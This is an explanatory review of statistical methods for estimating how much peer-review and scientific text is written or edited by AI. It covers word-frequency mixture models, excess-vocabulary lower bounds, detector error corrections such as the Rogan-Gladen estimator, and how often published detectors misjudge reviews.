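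With one pooled reference for all the groups, the estimates averaged 4.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between groups. The estimate was below 1% in mathematics and physics, but 17% in economics and management and 17% in the arts, humanities and education. Estimates averaged 9% for abstracts from the United States and 1% or less for those from Russia. The large differences disappeared when Wu and Yao shuffled the abstracts at random among the groups, so the differences reflect real variation in how people write.

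The researchers then gave each group its own reference sample. This made the groups comparable, cutting the standard deviation from 5.2 points to 1.6, but the false baseline still averaged 4% to 5%. Part of that baseline may come from a shortcut in the calculation, which uses each word's share of all words as if it were the proportion of sentences that contain the word.

For articles from 2025, the pooled reference gave higher estimates of AI use than the group references for the United States, the United Kingdom and other mainly English-speaking countries, and lower estimates for Russia, Brazil and Japan. Wu and Yao do not claim that the group references are unbiased, so the comparison shows the likely direction of the error but not its size. A ranking of countries or subjects by AI use that relies on a single pooled reference could partly reflect differences in how people wrote before AI.

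Similar problems can arise when researchers apply word rates measured in one collection to another. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, using rates that earlier researchers had measured on bioRxiv, a site for biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The average estimated AI share was 4.6% for 2021, 5.0% for 2022 and 19% for 2025. Zheng and colleagues treat 5% as the level to expect without AI, which leaves a rise of about 14 points by 2025. Because they published this baseline, readers can make the adjustment themselves.

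### Why a small reference sample is not enough

Reference samples are expensive to make. For *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) planned to apply the method to ICLR reviews up to 2025 but dropped the plan because GPT-4 would have had to write a review for every paper, about 39,000 in the original study. Huang also rejected a small pilot with fewer AI reviews because it would be a different, unvalidated method.

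The most telling words are very rare in human text. Huang counted the adjectives in 574,272 sentences from ICLR 2023 reviews and found "commendable" 27 times, "intricate" 18 times and "meticulous" only twice. A human reference of 10,000 sentences would almost certainly not contain "meticulous", so the word's estimated human rate would be zero and the calculation would treat every new sentence containing it as certain AI work. Dropping the word avoids this but discards some of the best evidence. Even with more than half a million sentences, Huang could only roughly estimate the increase in "meticulous" between 2023 and the next two conferences, at about 22-fold with an interval from 5-fold to 87-fold.

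More common words give more stable estimates but still need large reference samples. If the four rates in the two-word example came from 1,000 human and 1,000 AI sentences, errors in those rates alone would add a standard error of about four percentage points to the estimate of π. Even with 100,000 new sentences, the standard error would be about four points, compared with half a point if the rates were known exactly.

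The bootstrap does not capture this error either. The version Wu and Yao describe, which follows the original procedure, resamples only the new sentences and keeps the reference rates fixed. Its interval therefore shows how much the estimate would change with different new sentences, but not with a different reference sample.

Huang considered replacing GPT-4 with a cheaper open-source model but decided against it because the AI rates are specific to the model that produced them. Switching would have meant repeating the tests on known mixtures, and the new model's reviews might not have resembled those that reviewers submitted in 2024 and 2025.

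When analysts split the reference by group, each group's sample matches its writers better than the pooled sample does, but it is much smaller, so the results are noisier. Wu and Yao found that their results became noisier when they included groups with fewer new abstracts. They kept words that appeared only once in a group, but required five appearances in the pooled reference. A separate reference is clearly worth having for a single conference with tens of thousands of old reviews, but may not be for a small workshop.

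### Checks to run before relying on an estimate

1. Generate the AI reference with the models that people were using in the period under study, and with prompts for the kind of use that π is supposed to count. Repeat the estimate with at least two prompts and two models, and publish the whole range. A reference from 2023 models is a poor guide to reviews written in 2026.

2. Mix old human text from the same venue with AI text in known proportions, and use a prompt and model for the test that had no part in the reference. Plot the estimates against the true shares, then use the plot to correct the real estimate.

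3. Run a placebo test on every group in the comparison and on several years. With nouns as the vocabulary, the estimate for NeurIPS rose from 2.1% in 2019 to 3.8% in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the human reference was going out of date by itself. A placebo test cannot detect later changes, such as writers learning to avoid marker words.

4. Repeat the estimate with a different kind of word. If adjectives and verbs give answers several points apart, the interval in the report should be at least that wide.

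5. Redraw the reference samples in the bootstrap as well as the new text, and redraw whole documents rather than single sentences, because sentences in the same review are not independent.

6. Report a share for the whole body of text or for large groups within it, not for single reviews.

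## Measuring the excess of words that AI systems favour

A mixture estimate depends on the analyst's guess about which models and prompts people used, because that guess shapes the AI reference sample. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) does not use such a sample. It adapts the method of excess mortality studies, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number that earlier years would predict. The analyst projects a marker word's frequency forward from the years before ChatGPT and attributes any surplus to AI.

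The method needs several years of comparable documents from before 2023. Scientific papers meet that condition well, so the main studies cover papers rather than reviews. Kobak and colleagues suggest using the method on peer reviews and grant applications too, and a conference could apply it to its reviews if it has kept the old ones.

### Two lower bounds

The unit here is the document, not the sentence. Let q be the proportion of new documents that contain the marker word at least once. Let h be the proportion that would have contained it without AI, and a the proportion among documents that an LLM wrote or edited. If an LLM had a hand in a share π of the documents, then

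q = (1 − π)h + πa

and therefore

π = (q − h) / (a − h)

The analyst can count q and project h, but a is unknown. It cannot exceed 1, because a word cannot appear in more than 100% of documents. Setting a to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible, which gives the smallest π that fits the data:

π ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h) ≥ q − h

The second inequality holds because 1 − h is at most 1. The simple gap, q − h, also makes sense without algebra, because if AI caused the surplus, an LLM touched every surplus document.

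Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Dmitry Kobak use the word "these" as an example in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. It appeared in 50% of PubMed Central abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from the earlier trend. The 17-point gap means π is at least 17%. Dividing the gap by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives a tighter lower bound of 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

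Neither figure sets an upper limit on π. If LLMs put "these" in 80% of the abstracts they edit, π would be 36%. At 60%, π would be 63%, and at 50%, an LLM would have edited every abstract.

### Counting several words together

A single word gives a weak lower bound because many AI-edited documents do not contain it. The largest excess that Kobak and colleagues report for one word in 2024 is for "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. They raised the bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set.

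They analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. To project a word's 2024 frequency, they added twice its growth between 2021 and 2022 to its 2022 level. If the word had become less common, they kept the 2022 level, which would, if anything, make the surplus too small. They left 2023 out of the projection because LLMs might already have affected it.

In 2024, 379 style words, such as "intricate" and "notably", appeared unusually often. A set of 291 rare style words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "within", gave 13.4. The average, 13.5%, is the estimated minimum share of 2024 abstracts that an LLM had processed. The agreement between the two sets supports the estimate, but they are not fully independent because both use the same abstracts and the same two baseline years.

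Longer texts are more likely to contain a marker word. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, searched for forms of "underscore" in PubMed Central, which includes full papers. The share of papers with the word rose from 3.6% in 2022 to about 20% in 2024. If the share would have stayed level without AI systems, they helped write at least about 16% of the 2024 papers.

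Andrew Gray's *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* covers all fields through Dimensions, a database with full-text search for many papers. Gray chose eight words, among them "pivotal", "additionally" and "valuable", and counted papers with at least two of them. Their share of all papers never grew by more than 11.5% in a year between 2017 and 2022. Two more years of growth at that rate would have meant about 849,000 such papers in 2024, but Gray found 1.58 million. The surplus is 12.2% of all papers that year, and the sharper bound would be about 14%.

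The surplus could also have come from the database adding more full text. To check this, Gray ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no obvious reason to expect LLMs to favour. The surplus was 0.6% for papers with at least one of the colours and slightly negative for papers with two. A change in indexing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this check doesn't test whether people had changed their writing style.

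When Gray searched only titles and abstracts for the same eight words, the surplus fell from 12.2% to 1.4%. A low minimum estimate of AI use may mean only that the text is short or the words are rare.

### From a floor to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues go further and treat the sharper bound as an estimate of π. They studied 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025, using the 379 marker words from the earlier study. They fitted a straight line to each frequency for 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025.

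A larger set of words increases *a*, because an LLM-edited paper is more likely to contain at least one of them. It also increases *h*, and the estimate becomes unstable when *h* is almost 1. The researchers therefore tried 19 sets, each containing every marker word below a given frequency. They discarded sets with a standard error above 2.5 points and kept the one with the highest bound.

| Text examined | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
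|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Whole abstract | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Whole Methods section | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| 255 words from the Discussion | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| 255 words from the Methods | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| 255 words from anywhere in the paper | 21% | 36% | 40% |

An estimated 89% of papers contain something an LLM wrote or edited, even if only a single revised paragraph. For a random 255-word extract, about the length of an abstract, the estimate is 40%.

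The researchers give two main reasons for reading the bound as an estimate. First, the highest bound usually came from a set with q close to 1, which implies that a was also close to 1, so setting a to 1 makes little difference. Second, they simulated 100,000 documents a year with 500 marker words and known values of π, and the method recovered every value to within two percentage points.

The high h in these sets weakens the first reason. With q at 95% and h at 83%, the formula gives 71% if a is 100%, but 86% if a is 97%. Assuming that a is 100% when it is lower only makes the estimate too low, so the result would still be a valid lower bound.

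A more serious problem is that the formula assumes LLM users would otherwise have written like everyone else. Suppose half of all papers come from writers who, without an LLM, would use a marker word in 90% of their papers, and half from writers who would use one in 50%. Only the second group uses an LLM, and all of its papers then contain a marker word. Then h is 70%, q is 95%, and the formula gives a supposed lower bound of 83%, although the true share is 50%. The simple gap, 25%, is still a valid lower bound.

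The real data resemble this example. In 2022 the marker words appeared in 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere. The 2025 estimates of LLM use were 37% for the first group and 72% for the second. Weighted by the number of papers, these average about 61%, while the estimate from the same words for all papers together is 68%. Papers with no recorded country and a changing mix of countries may explain part of the difference, but it is in the same direction as in the example.

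The simulation could not reveal this problem because it gave all the human documents the same word rates. It also took h from simulated human text whose style did not change over time. The simulation shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real papers.

Choosing the set with the highest bound can also favour sets that are high by chance. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, tested this by applying the procedure to Korean abstracts from January to August 2026. When Lee used the same journals to choose the frequency limit and to measure the result, the estimate was 81.1%. When Lee chose the limit on half of the journals and measured on the other half, it was 72.1%. In the first case h was 94%, so an error of one point in h would have moved the estimate by 3.1 points, compared with 0.9 points in the second.

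The 89% figure is therefore good evidence that LLM assistance had become very common in biomedical papers by the end of 2025. Its published standard error of three percentage points is too small, though, because it leaves out differences between writers and any change in human style.

### Whether human vocabulary would have followed its old trend

All these figures depend on h, which nobody can observe after 2022. If the human rate for "these" had risen to 40% by December 2025 instead of the projected 33%, the simple gap would shrink from 17 points to 10, and the sharper bound from 25% to 17%.

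Most scientific vocabulary stayed on its earlier course. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words, counting inflected forms together, through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged, 199 declined and 71, including "delve", rose and then fell. The other 93% fitted none of these patterns. This is evidence against a general upheaval in scientific language, but it cannot show how people would have used the marker words without AI, because those words are by definition among the exceptions.

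As a more direct test, Kobak and colleagues repeated their analysis for each year from 2013 and found no word more than one point above its projection before 2020. During the pandemic, words such as "covid" jumped by up to six points, so human vocabulary can clearly depart from its trend within a year. But nearly all of those words were about the subject of the research, whereas nearly all the surplus words of 2024 were matters of style.

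A projection also becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. Lee ran placebo tests on Korean abstracts from several years before ChatGPT. The false surplus for a single style word was up to 1.4 points in one-year projections and up to 6.3 points in four-year projections. Very common words caused most of these errors, since a small relative change in a word that appears in half of all abstracts amounts to several points. Counting only words at least 1.5 times as frequent as expected cut the largest four-year error to 2.2 points.

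These errors are small compared with the surpluses of recent years, so ordinary drift cannot explain most of the rise. But the tests stop at 2022, so part of the rise could still come from people picking up AI vocabulary from what they read.

### A bound with its conditions attached

Lee calls the result a "conditional lower bound", which depends on three conditions. The first is that, without LLMs, each word would have followed its old trend, apart from errors of the size found in the placebo tests. The second is that only LLM processing produced the surplus. The third, which is true by construction, is that one abstract can add at most one to a word's count. The first and third conditions alone make the surplus a lower bound on the share of abstracts whose wording departs from the old trend. It is a lower bound on AI use only if the second condition also holds, which Lee assumes rather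 than demonstrates.

The study covers 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. To avoid choosing words that were more frequent only by chance, Lee selected them using half of the journals and measured their excess in the other half. This gave 47 words for 2026. At least one of them appeared in 60.1% of abstracts, compared with an expected 27.0%, a gap of 33.0 percentage points after rounding.

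| Calculation | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single word, simple gap | 3.5% | 10.5% | 16.1% |
| Set of words, simple gap | 7.8% | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Same set, sharper bound | 9.3% | 33.8% | 45.3% |
| Set chosen to maximise the sharper bound | 9.3% | 41.9% | 72.1% |

The estimates in the 2026 column range from 16% to 72% for the same collection of abstracts. They are consistent, because 16% is a lower bound and the true share could be 72%. But two excess-word results are comparable only if the researchers used the same formula and selected the words to count in the same way.

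One word in the Korean data casts doubt on whether LLMs caused the whole surplus. The Korean for "structural" appeared in 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 and 15.1% in 2026, one of the largest rises in the study. Lee had five AI models draft, polish, rewrite and translate abstracts under 16 sets of conditions, and it never appeared in more than 6% of the results. Researchers may be using other tools that favour the word, or Korean academic style may have changed for human reasons. The word is not among the 47, so the 33.0% does not depend on it, but other words may have risen for similar reasons.

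The same experiment gives a rough idea of a, which the bound replaces with 1. At least one of the 47 words appeared in 61% to 70% of abstracts that the models drafted at normal length from a title, 40% to 48% of those they rewrote from an existing abstract, and 26% to 35% of those they lightly polished, against 24% of the originals. With the drafting rates, the formula for π gives a share of 77% to 97% for 2026. The polishing rates are too low to produce the observed surplus, even with a π of 100%.

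These conversions depend again on prompts and models, which the excess-word method was meant to avoid, and Lee presents them as scenarios, not estimates. They also show that the floor is likely to miss some AI use. An institution that bans polishing could see almost no surplus of marker words even if many of its reviewers broke the rule.

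## Correcting a detector's count for its errors

When an institution runs a detector over its texts, the count of flagged items is wrong in a predictable way. Epidemiologists met the same problem in medical screening, where a test misses some people who are ill and flags some who are healthy, so the proportion who test positive differs from the proportion who are ill. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that converts the first proportion into the second. It also works for AI detectors, provided the analyst knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity on the texts in question.

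### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

A flagged text is either an AI text that the detector caught or a human text that it flagged by mistake. If p is the apparent share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives p = (1 − Sp) + π × (Se + Sp − 1), and therefore

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the apparent share minus the false positive rate. The denominator is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is how far the apparent share would rise if π went from zero to 100%. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 12.5%, so the formula gives 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%, which is the true share.

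Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula fails when a test flags cases and non-cases equally often. The formula's denominator is then zero, and the apparent share is the same whatever the true share π is.

Now suppose a detector with 70% sensitivity flags 20% of a conference's reviews. If its false positive rate is 0.2%, π is 0.198 / 0.698, or about 28%. If the rate is 4.6%, π is 0.154 / 0.654, or about 24%. Saha and colleagues measured both rates for the same detector, Fast-DetectGPT. The rate was 0.2% on reviews that people wrote alone and 4.6% on reviews that people wrote and an LLM polished. The correction therefore depends on what share of the human-written reviews were polished this way. If half were, the false positive rate is 2.4% and π is about 26%. In all three cases the raw 20% is too low, because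 the AI reviews the detector misses outnumber the human reviews it wrongly flags.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The estimate has three sources of chance error: the texts under study, the AI texts used to measure sensitivity and the human texts used to measure specificity. If there are n, m and r of these, the variance is approximately

Var(π) = [p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

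Suppose the 20% comes from 10,000 reviews, and the organisers measured the 70% sensitivity and 4.6% false positive rate on 200 texts each.

| Source of error | Texts | Part of the top line | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews under study | 10,000 | 0.000016 | 8% |
| Test of sensitivity | 200 | 0.000058 | 29% |
| Test of specificity | 200 | 0.000128 | 63% |

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 28%. Treating the two error rates as exact would understate the standard error as 0.6 points. Collecting ten times as many reviews would reduce it only from 2.2 points to 2.1, while ten times as many test texts would reduce it to 0.9.

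Correcting a medical survey for test errors can give an imprecise estimate if those errors were measured on a small sample. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate study had tried the same kind of test on 221 women with HIV and 32 without, and the test wrongly flagged one of the 32. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the estimate's variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which was measured on only those 32 women.

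A large survey does not remove the uncertainty that comes from a test's error rates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, considered a Spanish COVID-19 survey of 61,075 people and assumed that 5% had tested positive. The test's published specificity was 100%, with an interval extending down to 96.5%. With the published sensitivity of 82.1%, a specificity of 100% implies that 6.1% of people had been infected, and a specificity of 96.5% implies 1.9%. Surveying more people could not narrow that range. Specificity can be measured more precisely for peer review, because a conference that has kept its old reviews can test a detector on tens of thousands of them.

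### Estimates below zero

The formula gives a negative π if a detector flags a smaller share of texts than its assumed false positive rate, and a π above 100% if it flags a larger share than its assumed sensitivity. Analysts usually replace these results with zero or 100%.

When hardly anyone uses AI, chance should often make the estimate slightly negative. An analyst who averages many small groups should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero pushes the average up. A clearly negative estimate suggests that the assumed false positive rate is too high. For example, if a detector flags 1% of 20,000 reviews but its maker reports a false positive rate of 3%, chance cannot explain the gap, so the true rate for these reviews must be lower.

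The Bayesian alternative always keeps π between zero and 100%. It describes each unknown by a probability distribution. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tests a version that starts by treating every value of π as equally plausible. The distributions for sensitivity and specificity come from the test results, so 140 catches out of 200 make a sensitivity near 70% the most plausible. A computer then draws combinations of the three unknowns in proportion to how well they fit the observed count, and the spread of π among them gives the interval.

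Flor and colleagues compared this method with older ones on almost a million simulated data sets. The Bayesian estimates were only slightly more accurate than the Rogan-Gladen ones. Traditional 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely, while the Bayesian intervals and Lang and Reiczigel's newer adjustment to the Rogan-Gladen interval contained it about as often as intended. The simulation drew its true shares evenly between zero and 100%, which matches the Bayesian method's starting assumption and so favors that method somewhat. When AI use is rare and there is little data, that assumption pulls the estimate upwards.

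### How often detectors misjudge peer reviews

Saha and colleagues provide the most useful error rates for peer review. Their collection has 50,156 reviews, including 3,499 old ones that people wrote without AI. For the harder part of the test, they had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write or polish reviews with at least four prompts for each kind of assistance. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "Mixed", but the researchers counted only "AI" as a flag. They set the thresholds of the three free detectors so that the detectors would flag none of a separate batch of old human reviews.

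| Detector | Full AI draft | AI expansion | AI-polished | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0–99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 95.8–96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 68.2–72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 40.9–46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6–22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Of the two figures for full drafts, one comes from simple prompts and the other from more detailed ones. Pangram's false positive rate of zero may be slightly too low, since the old reviews are public and the company could have trained on them. Its documentation gives a rate of about one in 10,000 for human text, which would not noticeably change an estimated total.

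The polishing column averages rates that vary widely by model. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished and 5.5% of those that Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, had polished. The researchers also accepted every suggestion from Grammarly, a writing assistant, in 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled none of the reviews "AI" and 11 "Mixed". When less careful prompts led an LLM to add material while polishing, Pangram labelled around 20% of the results "AI".

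### The 21% figure for ICLR 2026

Emi's figure of 21% for ICLR 2026 reviews fully generated by AI is an apparent share, so an analyst can use these error rates to examine it. The correction has to cover four kinds of review instead of two. The share of reviews with a given label is each kind's true share times the rate at which that kind receives the label, summed over the four kinds. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put such rates in a matrix, which an analyst inverts to calculate the true shares from the labelled shares. Pangram's rates in the harder test were as follows.

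| Kind of review | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "Mixed" | Labelled "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI draft | about 98% | under 2% | under 2% |
| AI expansion | 92.6% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| AI-polished | 3.1% | 22.2% | 74.7% |
| Human only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If d, e and s are the true shares of full drafts, expansions and polished reviews, the first column gives

0.21 = 0.98d + 0.926e + 0.031s

The detector's errors on polished reviews barely change the estimate. With no expansions and no polishing, d is 21.4%. If reviewers had polished every review that wasn't a full draft, d would still be 18.9%. Careless polishing would matter more. If 30% of all reviews were carelessly polished and the detector flagged 20% of those, they would account for six of the 21 points, although an LLM would have added some of their content.

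Expansions make a much larger difference because Pangram labels them "AI" almost as often as full drafts. The table below excludes polishing.

| True share of expansions | Implied share of full AI drafts | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 21.7% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 22.0% |
| 15% | 7.3% | 22.3% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The total hardly changes, so 21% is a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews whose full text an LLM composed, but a poor estimate of the share to which the reviewer contributed nothing. Saha and colleagues make the same objection but do not estimate how many expansions there were. The ICML survey suggests that expansions are not rare, but it counted people at a different conference.

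The other two labels can't determine the shares of all four kinds of review, because three labels that add up to 100% supply only two independent equations for three unknown shares. A fourth label would help little unless it separated full drafts from expansions. Their rows in the table are nearly identical, and dividing by the tiny difference between them has the same effect as a tiny denominator in the two-category formula.

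These error rates also don't seem to fit ICLR. Emi's detector found some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, so at least 29% must have received one of the intermediate labels. According to the table, only about 18% could have been labeled "Mixed", even if reviewers had polished everything that wasn't a full draft. Emi's version sorted reviews into five levels instead of three and may have been more sensitive to light editing, or reviewers may have edited more heavily with AI than in the test collection. The table is therefore better evidence that the 21% could include expansions than it is for any exact split.

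### The correction in current research

Elazar and Antoniak, in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used the formula on computer science papers to correct the mixture estimates described earlier, rather than a detector's count. On papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share was practically zero, the mixture method gave estimates of 13.1% AI text for papers that survey existing research and 1.9% for the rest. They used these as the two groups' false positive rates and assumed that the method missed no AI text, which reduces the formula to (p − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate).

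The estimates given earlier, 21.4% for surveys and 14.0% for other papers, are already corrected. Running the formula backwards gives raw figures of about 32% and 16%, so the correction cut the gap between the two groups from 16 points to seven. Both estimates assume that the detector misses no cases, so they are too low if it misses any. If it caught only 80% of cases, the estimates would be about 28% and 18%, and the gap would be ten points.

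*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026) accounts for uncertainty more fully by estimating the hidden share, the error rates of two detectors and the sampling error together in one Bayesian model. The researchers ran a free version of Pangram on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, and also ran Binoculars on the English pages. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false positives, which gave them a separate specificity for each language, length and type of site, and they took sensitivity from collections of known AI text. The model put the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text at about 24% by August 2026, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

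That interval looks narrow, given that the free Pangram's sensitivity to English AI text ranged from 66% to 100% across the test collections. The model allows sensitivity to change after 2021, but a fall in sensitivity would look the same in the data as a fall in AI use, so the researchers had to assume that any change in sensitivity was small. They also excluded some of the easiest test data because the detector had trained on closely related texts. Including that data would have raised the detector's measured sensitivity from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the final estimate by about a fifth.

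Researchers who evaluate AI systems use the same correction. They often ask one LLM to judge whether another model's answers are right, then report the proportion it approves. Lee and colleagues show that for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, this proportion is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. Their remedy is to have people label a few hundred answers, estimate the judge's error rates from those labels, and report an interval that includes the uncertainty in the rates.

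They also offer a rule for dividing the labelling budget, and it applies to detectors too. When the detector rarely flags anything, most of the budget should go to human-written texts. If it flags 5% of texts and its two error rates are similar, the rule gives about 19 human-written texts for every AI-written one.

### Error rates from the wrong population

An analyst nearly always measures a detector's sensitivity and specificity on one set of texts and applies them to another. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the two sets have different proportions of true cases, as long as the error rates are the same. An analyst can therefore use a test set that is half AI text to correct the count for a conference where the true share is 5%.

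The share of flagged texts that are AI work depends on how common AI use is among all the texts screened, as in the earlier example of Schnell's essays. If an analyst checks a sample of flagged texts from one conference and finds that 90% are AI work, multiplying the next conference's count by 0.9 could give the wrong answer, because AI use may be more or less common there.

The formula gives wrong results if the error rates change, and detectors' error rates change a lot. The LogLikelihood detector, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, caught 97.8% of the drafts that GPT-4o and a Llama model wrote from a simple prompt, but 46.0% of the drafts in Saha and colleagues' harder set. If it flagged 20% of a conference's reviews, the corrected share would be 20% using the 97.8% rate and 43% using the 46.0% rate.

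A detector's catch rate also depends on the subject of the text. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, report that Pangram 4, a later version of the commercial detector, catches over 99% of AI text in its maker's evaluation, which excludes mathematical prompts. They had leading models rewrite proofs from papers that predate ChatGPT, then gave Pangram 4 the text extracted from the resulting PDFs. It caught 32.4% of the AI-written proofs and 69.4% of AI-written ordinary paragraphs from the same kind of paper. If AI wrote 10% of a journal's proofs, the detector would flag about 3.2% of them, and an analyst who corrected for a 99% catch rate would report 3.3%. Resetting the threshold on human-written mathematical papers raised the catch rate to 65.6%, so part of the loss came from the original threshold.

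False positive rates vary just as much from one set of text to another. The web study set the free Pangram detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human text in its test collections. On real web pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These false positives were concentrated on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same period, so early AI text can't explain the free detector's higher rates.

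Comparisons between groups are especially prone to error. Suppose AI wrote 12% of the reviews in one field and 10% in another, and a detector catches 70% of them in both. Its false positive rate is 2% in the first field and 6% in the second because people there write differently, but the organisers use the average, 4%, for both. The detector flags 10.2% of reviews in the first field and 12.4% in the second. Subtracting 4% and dividing by 0.66 (the 70% detection rate minus the 4% false positive rate) gives corrected estimates of 9.3% and 12.7%. The raw counts already put the fields in the wrong order, and the correction widened the gap because the division enlarges any error left after the subtraction.

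Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with AI judges. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.18 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.53 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler advises measuring the error rates separately for each model and using one set for several models only if the rates agree. An organiser who wants to compare fields or countries could do the same with old reviews from each.

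Error rates also depend on text length. Saha and colleagues warn against applying their rates, which come from short reviews, to whole papers. A detector that scores a long paper passage by passage has many chances to make an error, and the author's style may cause the same error in every passage.

Old reviews from the same conference are the best source for the false positive rate, since they cover the same subjects in the same form and share many of the same writers. But they contain no LLM-polished text, so they only show how often the detector flags reviews written without an LLM. To measure how often it flags polished reviews, organisers would have to polish a sample of the old ones with the models that reviewers currently use. To measure sensitivity, they would also need to generate full drafts, guessing which models and prompts reviewers use.

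Even a detector built for the job can make more errors on text from a model missing from its training data. Saha and colleagues trained their own classifier on peer reviews, and it beat the commercial products on reviews from models in its training data. It caught every full draft in the harder set and flagged 1.4% of the polished reviews. When they left Qwen's reviews out of the training data, it flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen had polished. When they left out a Llama model, it caught as few as 87.5% of that model's full drafts.

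## Checking what the data can determine without verified cases

Organisers rarely have real reviews that they know AI wrote, so a detector's sensitivity is usually uncertain. The share of AI-written reviews is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would narrow it to a single value. Without verified AI cases, the share often isn't identifiable, and collecting more unverified reviews does not change that.

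### One set of reviews, two answers

Suppose a detector gives each review a low, middle or high score. The organisers know how the detector scores old human reviews and have 10,000 new reviews, but they have no known AI reviews for comparison.

| Score | Old human reviews | New reviews | AI reviews, if π is 20% | AI reviews, if π is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 64% | 0% | 40% |
| Middle | 16% | 18% | 26% | 21% |
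| High | 4% | 18% | 74% | 39% |

The last two columns both reproduce the new reviews exactly. Any share from 20% to 100% fits equally well, with a different pattern of AI scores for each. A share below 20% doesn't fit, because the human reviews alone would then produce more low scores than the organisers found.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that the popular methods for this problem always estimate the largest share that the known kind of text could have, which here gives 80% human and 20% AI.

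This answer is right if the two kinds of text are irreducible, meaning that neither contains a hidden portion of the other. AI reviews contain a hidden portion of human text if some fraction of them have the same distribution of scores as human reviews. In the 40% column, half of the AI reviews do, because the column is an even blend of the human column and the 20% column. The popular methods would count those 2,000 reviews as human and report 20% instead of 40%. Light polishing could easily cause this error, since a review with a few AI-corrected sentences probably scores much like an unaided one.

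If the human reference sample is clean, the only problem is human text hidden among the AI reviews. If the reference is contaminated, AI text hidden in it is a problem too. For that case, *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) gets a unique answer by choosing the split that makes the two kinds of text as different as possible. This rule picks one answer without showing that it is correct, and real human and AI writing may be more alike than that split implies.

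The anchor condition is stricter, requiring a feature that occurs in only one of the two kinds of text. Low scores are an anchor if AI reviews never get them. The organisers can then divide the share of new reviews with low scores (64%) by the share of human reviews with low scores (80%) to find that people wrote 80% of the new reviews. The organisers must already know how often the anchor occurs in its kind of text. If a phrase that only AI uses turns up in 5% of new reviews, AI contributed to at least 5%, but the organisers can't tell how many AI reviews lack the phrase.

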